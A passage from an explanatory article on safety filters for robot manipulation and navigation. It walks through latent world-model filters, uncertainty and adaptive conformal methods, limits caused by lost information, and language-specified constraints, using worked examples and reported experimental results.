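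Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 runs for a task with an open bag of Skittles. In 1,000 runs the arm moved randomly, in 150 it picked up the bag without spilling, and in 150 it spilled. Their encoder, a pretrained image network, turns each camera view into nearly 100,000 numbers, which is far too many for the grid method.

To label each run, someone finds the first frame that shows a failure, and every later frame counts as a failure too. The lead author labelled all 1,300 runs in about two and a half hours, or roughly seven seconds per run, without defining a spill in terms of positions or speeds. A small network then learns to give each latent state a score ℓ(z), which is positive if the scene looks safe and negative if it looks like a failure. This score serves as the margin function, but it isn't a distance, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean a bag is twice as far from spilling as one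 that scores 0.4.

The classifier recognises only failures that have already happened. To find the states from which a spill has become unavoidable, Nakamura and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. The trials take place inside the world model, so the real robot spills nothing during this stage. Each trial improves an estimate of the safety value V with the discounted safety Bellman equation:

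V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min { ℓ(z), max over actions of V(next z) }

Here the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. If γ were exactly 1, this would be the backward rule of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability without the minimum over disturbances. The learned value is therefore based on the assumption that the world model's prediction is correct.

Suppose the arm is holding the bag at a slant and nothing has fallen out, so ℓ(z) = 0.8. The world model predicts the results of three actions, and the current estimates of V for the resulting states are −0.4 for pulling up, 0.1 for holding still and 0.3 for lowering the bag. The highest of these is 0.3, which is less than 0.8, so the minimum is 0.3. With γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35.

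Discounting makes the calculation converge to a single answer. If two candidate value functions differ by at most 1, they differ by at most γ after one update, γ² after two, and so on towards zero. But discounting also makes the result too optimistic. If the best available next value were −0.05, the robot could not avoid failure, but with γ = 0.9 the update would give 0.08 − 0.045 = 0.035, which counts as safe. Nakamura and colleagues set γ to 0.9999, which gives about −0.05 here and so has the correct sign.

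Nobody can run this update for every possible latent state, so one neural network approximates V and another learns which action is safest. While the robot works, the world model predicts the latent state that the nominal command would lead to. If V at that state is above a small threshold, the robot executes the command. Otherwise, it takes the safest action instead. For the bag task, the threshold is 0.3 rather than zero to allow for errors and delays, and the check runs 15 times a second.

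### Three tests

Nakamura and colleagues began with a simulated car that moves at constant speed and has to steer around an obstacle. Its state has only three variables (two for position, one for heading), so a grid solver can compute the true safe set exactly. The latent filter received images of the scene, and a comparison filter, trained with the same reinforcement learning software, received the true state.

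They measured agreement with the grid by the F1 score, which combines the share of states declared safe that really are safe with the share of safe states that the filter finds. The latent filter scored 0.984 and the comparison filter 0.987, where 1 is perfect. Because more than three quarters of the states are safe, this score reveals little about how often a filter makes the dangerous error of declaring an unsafe state safe. The latent filter made that error on only about 1.4% of the unsafe states, against 5% for the comparison filter. Its fallback policy was slightly worse at steering. From 250 starting states in which a crash was avoidable, the latent filter's policy avoided it in 240 and the comparison policy in 246.

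In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over, though it could touch, push and tilt them. The nominal controller, a policy trained with a penalty for toppling blocks, toppled a red block in 36% of runs from 50 starting positions. With the latent filter, this fell to 20%, and the arm lifted the green block safely in the other 80%.

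The main competitor, SQRL, used the same world model and classifier but estimated the risk of a future violation instead of the worst future safety margin. With SQRL at one risk threshold, the robot toppled blocks in 28% of runs. A stricter threshold reduced this only to 22% and left 70% of runs unfinished. In a recorded run that ended in failure, the latent filter's value turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. The classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen.

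The third test used a real Franka arm and the open bag of Skittles. To get a policy that would spill, Nakamura and colleagues trained one on 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing fell out. With the bag open, this policy spilled in 11 of 15 lifts, often losing most of the contents. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, losing a single Skittle in three of those lifts and 24% of the bag in the fourth. The filter didn't worsen the results of a good policy, which dropped one Skittle in 15 lifts both with and without it.

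Fifteen lifts are enough to suggest that the filter helps, but too few to estimate precisely how often it fails. A 95% confidence interval for 4 spills in 15 lifts runs from about 8% to 55%. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation has no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can each be wrong.

They also replayed a dangerous lift with unfamiliar bags. The filter still prevented spills when the Skittles bag was green or purple, or when a black cloth covered the table. It failed with bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder treated the new bags as similar, while the transition model had never learned how a stiffer bag moves.

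### What the camera doesn't show

On the paper's project page, Nakamura and colleagues attribute much of the remaining spillage to partial observability, meaning the sensors don't reveal everything that matters. The cameras cannot show where the Skittles are inside the bag, so the filter occasionally lets one or two fall. A worse spill happened when the bag's open end was out of view of both cameras.

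This explanation is plausible, but the Skittles experiment didn't test it, since the robot never had a sensor that could locate the sweets. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) compared safety filters with and without the relevant sensor on other tasks in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* In one task, an arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax went above 72°C. A filter with only a colour camera failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials. A filter that also had an infrared camera prevented it in all 20.

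Kim and colleagues use the term "estimation gap" for cases where the image doesn't reveal whether the failure is happening now. Ordinary accuracy figures can hide this problem. A simple classifier using the colour camera's encoding classified 87% of wax images correctly, mainly because most of them were safe. When Kim and colleagues gave safe and overheated images equal weight, its score fell to 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier using the infrared encoding scored 98%.

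In a prediction gap, the camera shows the failure when it happens but gives too little warning. Kim and colleagues had a robot arm tip an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a world model with only a colour camera gave a spill less than a 20% chance for over half of the motions that caused one. With a touch sensor on the finger, which could detect the bottle's weight, the model made this mistake only once.

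Extra sensors aren't always available once a robot is at work, so Kim and colleagues also tried remedies for robots that have only a colour camera. For the wax, they used infrared data during training, which pushes the latent state to retain any visual clues to temperature, such as melting. For the rice, they used conformal calibration to make the controller more cautious the more often the model had missed failures. Both remedies improved safety but made the robot more conservative. That is hard to avoid when a full bottle and an empty one look the same, because any caution about the full one also applies to the empty one.

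### Hazards missing from the training data

The M&M's experiment suggests that a world model also cannot reliably predict an accident unlike anything in its recordings, and may predict something harmless instead. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrates this with a simulated car whose training data included no drives into one of two forbidden regions. When the world model predicted such a drive, its images showed the car jumping out of the region and reappearing somewhere safe, so a filter that relies on these predictions will allow the drive.

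Their remedy, UNISafe, measures how unfamiliar a predicted step is. They train several networks to predict the same next latent state from different starting weights. Where the recordings contain plenty of similar steps, the networks learn to agree, and where they contain few, the networks tend to disagree. The disagreement, u, excludes randomness that all the networks expect, such as the bounce of a dropped object. The new margin is

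min { ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant and ε is a threshold. If u exceeds ε, the margin is negative even when the classifier's score is high. The value function then treats unfamiliar situations as failures, and the fallback policy steers away before it reaches them.

Conformal prediction uses held-out recordings to set the threshold ε. The resulting guarantee limits false alarms, in which familiar motion is counted as unfamiliar. It doesn't give the probability of catching a real hazard, because that would require examples of the hazards missing from the data, which nobody has.

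Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the unfiltered policy failed 41% of the time, an ordinary latent filter reduced this to 30%, and UNISafe reduced it to 20%. UNISafe also overrode the policy far more often than the ordinary filter did (38% against 7%) and left more runs unfinished (8% against 1%). Seo and colleagues then replayed 50 command sequences that had toppled a real Jenga tower. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the ordinary filter.

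Avoiding the unfamiliar makes sense if the training data cover nearly everything the robot needs to do. But in an open world, a new home has many harmless things missing from the training data, and a robot that treats them all as dangerous won't get much done. A later simulation by Cao and Bansal, whose own method appears below, supports this concern. When they altered the timing of the world model or the images, UNISafe had the fewest failures of any filter they tried, but it often left the robot stuck.

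### A different constraint for each occasion

The Skittles filter enforces only one rule. If a householder wants to protect something else, someone has to label new failures and train a new value function. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user specify the constraint while the robot is in use, by providing an image of the unwanted outcome.

The encoder turns the user's image into a latent state z_c. Another network, the projector, converts z_c and the present state z into vectors that lie close together when the failures are similar. The margin is minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors, where a similarity of 1 means they point in the same direction. A conformal threshold determines how similar a scene must be to the user's image to count as a failure. If the threshold is 0.8, for example, a scene with a similarity of 0.85 is a failure and one with 0.6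 is not. During training, random images from the recordings replace the user's image, so the value function learns to handle many constraints at once.

In the car simulation, Agrawal and colleagues tested AnySafe with 50 different constraint images, and it averaged an F1 score of 0.971. A latent filter built for one fixed obstacle scored 0.980 on that obstacle. AnySafe misclassified 8% of unsafe states as safe, twice the fixed filter's 4%. Without the projector, this error rate rose to 48%, so the world model's similarity measure was no use on its own for identifying unsafe states.

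They then had a real Franka arm sweep chocolates across a table, with a photograph showing where the chocolates must not go. They replayed 30 recorded sweeps that headed for the forbidden area and report that AnySafe let the chocolates come too close less than 2% of the time. Three separate filters, each trained for one region, did worse. When the forbidden area lay between two of those regions, only AnySafe detected it.

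Agrawal and colleagues state that AnySafe works only for images like those in the world model's training data. The meaning of a photograph also depends on how the projector was trained. They trained it to treat images as similar when the objects are in similar positions, so a photograph of chocolates in a corner means "no objects in this corner". The user can choose the forbidden place at the last minute, but the engineer has already decided that the constraint is about places. If the projector were trained differently, the same photograph could mean "no chocolate on the table" or "no brush this close to the edge".

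### When the predictions are wrong

UNISafe relies on disagreement between networks, but networks trained on the same recordings can agree on a wrong answer. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows this with a car that enters a slippery patch and moves 1.5 times as fast as it did in training. The positions and steering commands are familiar, and only their effect has changed. The networks keep agreeing, u stays below its threshold, and the car hits an obstacle.

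At every step, Cao and Bansal's filter instead measures the distance between the latent state that the world model predicted and the one that the encoder computes from the new image. It uses the recent errors to draw a ball around the next prediction, searches the ball for the lowest V, and bases its decision on that value. When predictions are accurate, the ball is small and the filter behaves almost like an ordinary one. In the slippery patch, the errors jump, the ball grows, and the filter turns the car away in time.

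The radius of the ball comes from adaptive conformal inference, a version of conformal prediction that keeps adjusting as data arrive. Suppose the filter may miss, meaning that the error exceeds the radius, in 20% of steps. With Cao and Bansal's step size, each miss lowers a working miss rate by four percentage points and each success raises it by one. After one miss, the working rate falls from 20% to 16%, so the next radius must cover 84% of the recorded errors instead of 80%. Because four successes offset one miss, the long-run share of misses settles near one in five. This holds even if the errors change over time, but capping the radius to keep the search from reaching absurd latent states weakens the guarantee.

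The theorem for the capped version is loose at the settings of the hardware experiment. It implies that, with at least 75% probability, the error exceeds the radius in at most about 56% of the steps in a ten-second run. Actual coverage may be much better. The theorem concerns prediction errors rather than spills or collisions, and it assumes new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may stop being true once the filter intervenes. Cao and Bansal say their method provides no formal safety guarantee. The method is also reactive, since the ball grows only after a prediction has gone wrong.

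The experimental results are more encouraging. Cao and Bansal compared four filters in 480 runs on a real Franka arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded throws under three conditions. All four filters rescued many failed throws under ordinary conditions. When someone had jerked the tomato out of the pan, only the adaptive filter and UNISafe still rescued many. When the images reached the world model ten steps late (two thirds of a second), the adaptive filter rescued twice as many throws as the best of the others. The search takes about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 18 for the ordinary latent filter, but this fits within the 67 milliseconds available.

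### One latent state for two different situations

Better predictions cannot help if the encoder discards the information needed to tell safe situations from unsafe ones. A filter that uses only z must treat two situations with the same z alike, even if only one is safe. So a proof that z stays in a safe region of the latent space does not by itself show that the robot stays physically safe.

*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives a simple example of the worst case of this problem. The physical state has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the encoder keeps only x₁. The robot controls x₁ directly, while x₂ grows at a rate proportional to its own size. The true safety value is h = 1 − x₁ − x₂ (with one constant in the example set to 1), and a negative h means failure.

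In two runs, x₁ = 0 and the robot does nothing. If x₂ starts at exactly 0, it stays there and h stays at 1. If x₂ starts at 0.01 and grows exponentially at a rate of 1 per second, then h = 1 − 0.01eᵗ, which falls below zero after about 4.6 seconds. The latent state is 0 throughout both runs. The world model predicts it with zero error, so Cao and Bansal's ball would not grow. No monitor that uses only the latent state and the commands can distinguish the two runs.

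A safety guarantee can still be possible if the hidden danger is limited. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which a barrier function on the latent state also protects the original system, with a margin for the latent model's error. Mootz and colleagues add a second margin, the fiber defect. A fiber is the set of physical states that share one latent state, and its defect is how much less safe a state in that set can be than a chosen reference state.

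The theorem requires that the latent barrier not overstate the safety of the reference states. The true safety value h can then fall below zero by at most the sum of two margins, the model-error margin and the fiber defect. The model-error margin is the steepness of the barrier times the largest prediction error, divided by the constant α in the barrier condition. With a steepness of 1, an error of 0.05 and α = 0.5, this margin is 0.1. If the fiber defect is 0.3, the theorem guarantees only h ≥ −0.4, which still permits failure. To guarantee h ≥ 0, the engineer has to subtract 0.4 from the barrier and check that the lowered barrier still satisfies the barrier condition. In the two-coordinate example, the fiber defect is infinite, so no subtraction is enough.

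Computing the fiber defect requires the true physical state, which a robot with only a camera lacks. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) replace the defect with a quantity called the overlap, which they can count from labelled recordings. They group recorded steps with similar latent states and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe steps that lie in a cell with at least one hazardous step.

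For example, suppose 100 safe steps fall into three cells. The first cell holds 50 safe steps and no hazards, the second holds 30 safe steps and one hazard, and the third holds 20 safe steps and nine hazards. The overlap is 50%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse the second and third cells to refuse all ten hazards, so it also refuses the 50 safe steps in those cells. Mootz and colleagues prove that no such filter can refuse every recorded hazard without refusing a share of the safe steps at least as large as the overlap.

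Mootz and colleagues used this measure to compare three ways of building a latent filter. In a simulated maze, a robot pushes a ball to a goal past a block that appears in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. The first design uses the latent state of an ordinary world model. The second adds the safety labels to the world model's training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder, used only by the filter, on the safety labels. They calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of hazardous actions.

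| Source of the filter's latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards due to the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The trained filters refuse fewer safe actions than the overlap because they can make different decisions within a cell. Without any filter, the planner also reached 72% of goals, but 37% of runs ended against a wall and 11% against the block. With the separate encoder, those two rates fell to 6% and 1%.

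The column for the block shows how a correct guarantee can mislead. The filter on the ordinary world model accepts only about 2% of all hazards, as its calibration guarantees, but 15% of those that the block causes. Most hazards in the maze come from the walls, so the filter's low error rate on those keeps the average low. Mootz and colleagues also prepared 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, with the same action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The ordinary filter never distinguished between the two scenes in a pair, because its encoder had discarded almost all information about the block. The separate encoder's filter judged both scenes correctly in 86% of the pairs.

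These results come from one simulated maze and one world model, and the calibration used random actions rather than a planner's. They suggest that a separate encoder may recover a missing fact if the camera image contains it, but that the robot needs another sensor if the image doesn't, as with the temperature of the wax. In either case, someone must have labelled the hazard. The separate encoder retained information about the block because hitting it counted as a failure in the training data. The same training would not teach it to retain information about a lamp cord caught round the handle of a pitcher.

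## Can people give a robot its constraints in words?

Someone who wants a robot to keep off a new rug could label images of the rug and train another filter, but telling the robot would be much easier. Words can also convey facts that a camera can't show, such as what the rug cost. But the filter still needs a failure set or a barrier function, so the system has to translate the instruction into a limit on the robot's motion.

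Adding the warning to the robot's instructions may not work well enough to replace the filter. Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output motor commands. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, found that an explicit constraint in the instruction can have little effect on what such a model does. These models learn by copying demonstrations, so a warning unlike anything in the demonstrations may not change their behavior.

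### From a sentence to a patch of floor

Santos, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, built a filter that accepts new constraints while a wheeled robot is driving. The robot starts with a map of walls and furniture and a safe set computed by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. A person then adds a constraint by saying, "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape."

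A vision-language model (VLM) has to find the tape. Most VLMs take images and text and answer in text, but this one, OWLv2, answers by drawing boxes around whatever matches the description. The camera also measures depth, so the robot can work out where on the floor the contents of the box lie. It adds that patch to the failure set:

new failure set = old failure set ∪ patch

The robot then has to recompute V. The state has only three variables, so a grid solver can handle it, but starting from scratch would be slow, so Santos and colleagues start from the previous V. New tape changes which nearby states are doomed but doesn't affect the far end of the building, so most of the old values are still right.

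In one simulated room, the update took three seconds. Until it finishes, the filter relies on values that do not fully account for the new patch, and a robot at the simulation's top speed of 1 m/s can travel three metres in that time. Santos and colleagues tested the delay by giving the warning 6, 9 or 12 seconds into a run. The 12-second warning came too late for the robot to stay out of the area, and the filter could only steer it out again as fast as possible. Reachability offers no stronger guarantee in that case, because it guarantees safety only if the robot starts inside the safe set, and the new constraint had put it outside.

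Four versions of the robot ran in two simulated homes, one with an exercise area and one with an expensive rug in the hallway. The versions differed in whether they received the spoken constraint and whether they had a safety filter. Without the constraint, the robot drove through the exercise area and over the rug, with or without a filter. With the constraint but no filter, the robot collided in the first home, and in the second it slowed down, found no way round the rug and drove over it. Only the version with both obeyed every constraint, and its filter was in control for 24% of the run in one home and 62% in the other.

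The results on a real robot were similar. A robot that had only its map crossed the taped area and reached its goal in 17.6 seconds, while the full system went around the tape and took 26.2 seconds. A planner that had the tape on its map but no filter hit a physical obstacle. These results are encouraging but limited, because they include only one pass-or-fail result for each version in each scene and no failure rate over repeated runs. The robot also avoided a coffee spill in one demonstration and dog toys and laundry in another, but Santos and colleagues report no measurements for either.

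In the exercise room, the wording of the command made a large difference to the area the robot marked. When the command named the "exercise station", the robot marked 4.04 times the true area, which was most of the room. When it named the "floormat and weights", the robot marked 0.83 times the true area, leaving at least 17% of it unprotected. Santos and colleagues attribute such gaps to a rule that maps only nearby pixels, and they found that the gaps had little effect on the driving.

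The update formula adds forbidden patches but never removes them, so the site of a spill stays forbidden after someone has mopped it up, as does anything the detector marked by mistake. Every instruction must also be translated into an area to avoid. Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, criticise this restriction to obstacle avoidance. In their navigation system, a language model fits the instruction into templates for several types of constraint, and a filter that plans ahead enforces the resulting constraints.

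### A cup of water near a laptop

Some hazards can't be marked on the floor. When a robot arm carries a cup of water near a laptop, the space above the laptop is off limits only because of what the arm is holding. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a language model to identify such spaces and barrier functions to keep the arm out of them.

The robot first combines between 50 and 200 colour and depth images into a 3D map. Software divides the map into objects, each with a cloud of points and a label such as "laptop". The language model, GPT-4o, then receives a description of the scene, the name of the held object and the name of one object on the map. It has to say whether a particular spatial relation between the two, such as "above", "under" or "around", would be unsafe. It also has to say whether the arm should be cautious near the object,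 and whether the arm may rotate what it is holding. For a cup of water and a laptop, the answers are:

- Unsafe relation: (laptop, above)
- Behaviour: (laptop, caution)
- Pose: constrained rotation

The software turns the relation "above" into a region of space. It copies the laptop's points, moves the copy up beyond the arm's reach, and fits a smooth closed surface around both sets of points. The surface is a superquadric, one of a family of shapes that includes ellipsoids and rounded boxes. Its formula g equals 1 on the surface, is less than 1 inside and is more than 1 outside, so h = g − 1 can serve as a barrier function for the gripper's position.

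With made-up dimensions, suppose that the region is 50 centimetres wide and the gripper approaches from the side, level with its centre. One shape in the family gives

h = (x/0.25)⁴ − 1

where x is the horizontal distance from the centre in metres. At 40 centimetres h is 5.6, at 30 centimetres it is 1.1, at the edge it is 0, and directly above the laptop it is −1. The filter keeps h from going negative, so the gripper cannot cross the edge.

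"Caution" lowers the speed at which the gripper may approach. In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues used α(h) = h² for ordinary motion and h²/4 for cautious motion. With the dimensions above, the gripper in ordinary motion may approach at up to 47 cm/s when it is 40 centimetres from the centre and 4 cm/s at 30 centimetres. In cautious motion, these limits fall to about 12 cm/s and 1 cm/s.

"Constrained rotation" was also meant to be a hard limit, keeping the gripper's orientation within a fixed range of what it was when the arm picked up the cup. But a hard limit on tilt can conflict with the other constraints and leave the filter with no permitted command, so Brunke and colleagues replaced it with a weighted penalty for tilting. The filter now minimises the sum of this penalty and the departure from the operator's command. In a simplified case with one wrist joint and a steady command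 to tilt, the cup tips until the penalty balances the command, and doubling the speed of the command doubles the final angle. The barrier guarantee therefore still applies to the space above the laptop, but it doesn't limit how far the cup tilts.

If the arm is holding a dry sponge, the language model lists no unsafe relation with the laptop and no need for caution, and the weight on tilting is zero. The arm may carry the sponge over the laptop and turn it freely, as long as it doesn't hit anything. The laptop is the same as before, so the difference comes entirely from the words "dry sponge". But the language model can't check whether the sponge is still dry. If somebody has used it since it got that label, the filter will let it drip on the keyboard.

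### What a violation rate of zero measures

Brunke and colleagues had people steer a real Franka arm through three scenes while it held various objects, with 40 runs per method. They measured the share of time steps that violated any constraint. For the cup of water near a laptop and books, the share was 59% without a filter and 42% with a filter that prevented only collisions. For a lit candle near balloons and a paper towel, it was 50% both without a filter and with the collision-only filter. With the full filter, the share was 0% in all eight combinations of scene and object.

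The filter also worked with learned policies in a real kitchen, where it stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove. In a small user study, operators moved 132 bottles an hour with the filter and 120 without it. Without the filter, they violated a constraint 5% of the time.

The violation rates of zero are good evidence that the arm obeys the constraints it has, but the language model named those constraints. If the model had answered "under" instead of "above", the arm could have carried water over the laptop and still had a violation rate of zero. In Tsai and colleagues' terms, this would be a failure of protection validity, because the robot would be enforcing the wrong constraint. The spatial constraints also leave out tilt, so the violation rates do not show that the cup stayed upright.

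Brunke and colleagues separately tested how well GPT-4o names constraints, using more than 50 constraints with known answers. When they asked for all the constraints at once, it found 78% of the correct ones, and only 29% of those it named were correct. When they asked one question at a time, these figures rose to 99% and 60%. At those rates, a home with 50 real constraints would get a list of about 83, including 33 it doesn't need. Extra constraints are safer than missing ones, but they can still stop the robot from doing its job. The figures may also overstate how well the method works, because the team adjusted the prompt until it did well enough on the test set.

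Asking about each object and spatial relation separately takes many questions. Brunke and colleagues use 12 spatial relations, so a table with 17 objects needs 204 questions for each thing the arm might hold. They also ask each question several times and take a majority vote. This is feasible when nothing on the table moves unless the robot moves it, and they tested only scenes of this kind.

### One filter for many sentences

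Santos and colleagues recompute the value function whenever someone adds a constraint, and Brunke and colleagues build new barrier functions for each scene. Both methods depend on turning the sentence that states the constraint into a shape. Tabbara and colleagues instead train one latent safety filter that takes the sentence as an input, so the same network can enforce different constraints.

Their encoder comes from π0.5, a vision-language-action model. It takes two camera images, the state of the gripper (its position, its orientation and how far it is open) and the sentence c, and compresses them into 2,048 numbers, z. The same scene therefore gives one z for "avoid the milk box" and another for "avoid the wine bottle". A second network, the critic, estimates Q(z, a), the worst safety margin that lies ahead if the robot takes action a and then behaves as safely as it can. Training uses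 the same discounted update as the Skittles filter, except that the margin now depends on the sentence:

h(s, c) = distance from the arm to the nearest object named in c − minimum allowed distance

The simulator supplies the exact distance during training. In use, the filter allows the nominal action if Q is above a small threshold. Otherwise, it tries at most a few hundred alternatives and picks the closest one that passes.

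Tabbara and colleagues tested this in simulation on three kinds of task. The robot had to move a block to a goal or wipe up dirt without touching the named objects, or stack coloured blocks in a given order. In the stacking task, the sentence named the next block, and the nominal controller always reached for a wrong block first. For comparison, they trained specialised filters, each for one object or colour. The table gives the results with camera images, across 50 scenes per task.

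| Task | Measure | No filter | Specialised filters | One filter for all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | Runs with a forbidden collision | 76% | 56% | 46% |
| Moving a block | Runs completed | 100% | 54% | 40% |
| Wiping | Runs with a forbidden collision | 84% | 58% | 72% |
| Wiping | Dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 6% |
| Stacking three blocks | Runs with only correct blocks grasped | 0% | 74% | 80% |
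| Stacking four blocks | Runs with only correct blocks grasped | 0% | 50% | 64% |

The single filter is roughly as good as the specialised ones. A difference of ten percentage points is only five scenes out of 50, so the table doesn't show which is better at moving blocks. It is clearer that neither kind reliably protects objects such as the wine bottle. In the wiping task, the single filter reduced the cleaning by about nine tenths and still let the arm hit a forbidden object in 72% of runs.

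Poor vision explains only part of this. When Tabbara and colleagues gave the single filter the exact positions of all objects, collisions in the wiping task fell from 72% to 48%, but in the block-moving task they stayed at 46%. Some of the remaining failures occurred when two forbidden objects stood close together and the filter steered the arm away from one and into the other.

The filter responded to the sentence rather than simply avoiding everything. In scenes with two objects, only one of which the sentence named, the controller drove the arm towards each in turn. In the block-moving task, the arm touched the named object in 26% of runs and the other in 74%. In the wiping task, the figures were 38% and 56%.

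The gap narrowed when the objects were new to the filter. With a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box, the arm hit the named object in 52% of block-moving runs and touched the other in 60%, a gap of 8 points, down from 48. In the wiping task, the gap fell from 18 points to 14. Tabbara and colleagues call this partial transfer, which seems to overstate the block-moving result. Stacking transferred better. With new colours, the share of correct runs was about the same for three blocks (82%, against 80% before) but fell from 64% to 44% for four.

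Other test sentences were slightly wrong, such as a request for a cube of a certain colour when the block of that colour was a cylinder. The robot still grasped only the correct blocks in 64% of runs. Some speakers might consider that a success, while others might prefer the robot to stop and ask.

All these sentences followed a template, either "avoid the" or "grasp the" followed by an object. The tests therefore covered new objects but no new type of constraint, such as keeping a cup upright. The filter has no guarantee, and the tested version isn't yet fast enough for a real arm. Choosing the closest safe action takes about 220 milliseconds, but the robot needs a command every 50, so the simulation had to pause. A simpler version that just executes the safest action takes 43 milliseconds but often completes fewer tasks.

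### Can a model recognise the failure someone describes?

The simulator could supply the margin h for "avoid the wine bottle" because that constraint can be measured as a distance. For constraints that can't, such as "don't spill anything", Tabbara and colleagues considered asking a VLM whether an image shows the failure described. They tested eleven models on 500 simulated images, half of which showed a failure. A failure meant the robot was touching an object it had been told to avoid, directly or through something else, or the object had been knocked over.

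The best model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, classified 95% of the safe images correctly but recognised only 56% of the failures. GPT-5.5 came next, with 91% and 53%. Five of the eleven models classified at least 98% of the safe images correctly but recognised fewer than one failure in ten. Their overall accuracy was close to 50%, about the same as random guessing, which would have recognised about half the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B made the opposite error, recognising 86% of the failures but raising false alarms on 64% of the safe images.

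A filter that used the best of these models to define its failure set would have counted 44% of the failures as safe. A still image can be a hard test, since an arm in front of a bottle may look as if it is touching it, and newer models may do better. Tabbara and colleagues conclude that VLMs may be useful for rough training labels but are not reliable enough to define what a running filter should prevent. Human labels, like those for the Skittles runs, are therefore still needed.

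### Risk by degrees

A barrier function treats the air just inside the region above the laptop as unsafe and the air just outside it as safe, although water spilled just outside could still reach the laptop. The region Brunke and colleagues use also extends straight up through anything in the way, so the robot can't carry water over a shelf that would protect the laptop. Lee, Guo and Kavraki (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation*, replace the boundary with a risk value for every point in the robot's workspace.

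For each pair of held object and nearby object, a language model provides six weights between 0 and 1, one for each direction (above, below and four sides). It also provides a distance σ over which the risk fades. The risk at a point is

risk = φ(A × w) × exp(−d²/2σ²)

Here w blends the weights according to the point's direction from the object, and d is the length of the shortest route between the point and the object through free space. A is the straight-line distance divided by d, so it equals 1 if nothing is in the way and falls as the detour gets longer. The function φ(u) = 50u + 999,950u²⁰⁰ rises slowly for most values of u and very steeply as u approaches 1.

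Lee and colleagues calculate the risk for a cup of water 23 centimetres from a laptop, with a weight of 0.99999 and σ = 15 centimetres. With nothing in between, the risk is about 308,000. With a table standing over the laptop, the shortest route grows to 39.5 centimetres and A falls to 0.58. The 200th power of 0.58 is practically zero, so the risk drops to 0.9.

The detour is only a proxy for protection, since a perforated shelf could lengthen the route without stopping much water. The result is also very sensitive to the language model's numbers because φ is so steep. Before the risk is reduced for distance, a weight of 0.99 gives a risk of about 134,000 and a weight of 0.95 gives about 83. Lee and colleagues intend 0.99 to mean "almost never go there" and 0.95 to mean "high risk", but it is hard to see why a language model should reliably tell the two apart. They rescale the whole field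 before planning, but this does not change the ratio between two hazards in the same scene.

A planner then looks for a path that is short and accumulates little risk. Lee and colleagues compared it with a planner that avoided only collisions, in three simulated household scenes. They scored the paths with reference risk maps that represented human judgement and were hidden from the planner. Near the laptop, the highest risk along the path fell from 0.999 to 0.691, and the path grew from 68 to 91 centimetres. For a wine glass carried through a group of fragile objects, the highest risk fell from 0.85 to 0.15, but the path almost doubled in length. People labelled the objects by hand in these tests, so the results don't include mistakes in perception or in the language model's judgement.

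In a separate test, three language models rated 30 pairs of objects as risky or safe, and agreed with human ratings on 27, 28 and 29 of them. All three made the same mistake on one pair whose order had been reversed, and a vote among models cannot correct an error they all make.

Graded risk lets a robot take a slightly worse route when there is no good one, whereas a hard constraint might leave it stuck. However, the robot is then no longer guaranteed to respect any semantic boundary. Collisions are still strictly forbidden, but the planner weighs the risk of spilling water on the laptop against a longer path, and it accepted a risk of 0.691.

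### The hazards that nobody mentions

A robot that waits for spoken constraints depends on someone noticing the hazard in time. This works well for preferences and standing facts, such as an expensive rug, because the owner knows about them long before the robot arrives. It works less well for accidents that are about to happen. If the lamp's cord has caught around the handle of the pitcher, nobody can warn the robot without noticing it first, and anyone who noticed would probably just free the cord.

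Brunke et al. and Lee et al. reduce this burden by having a language model consider every nearby object, but the designer still chooses in advance which questions the model answers. Brunke et al. offer 12 relations and still want to add others such as "blocking". Lee et al. offer six directions fixed to the workspace, so a weight cannot follow a knife's blade as the knife turns. Both also consider objects in pairs, while the danger from the lamp involves three objects. A language model asked about the lamp and the pitcher might sensibly answer that the robot should keep them apart, but that would not save the pitcher.

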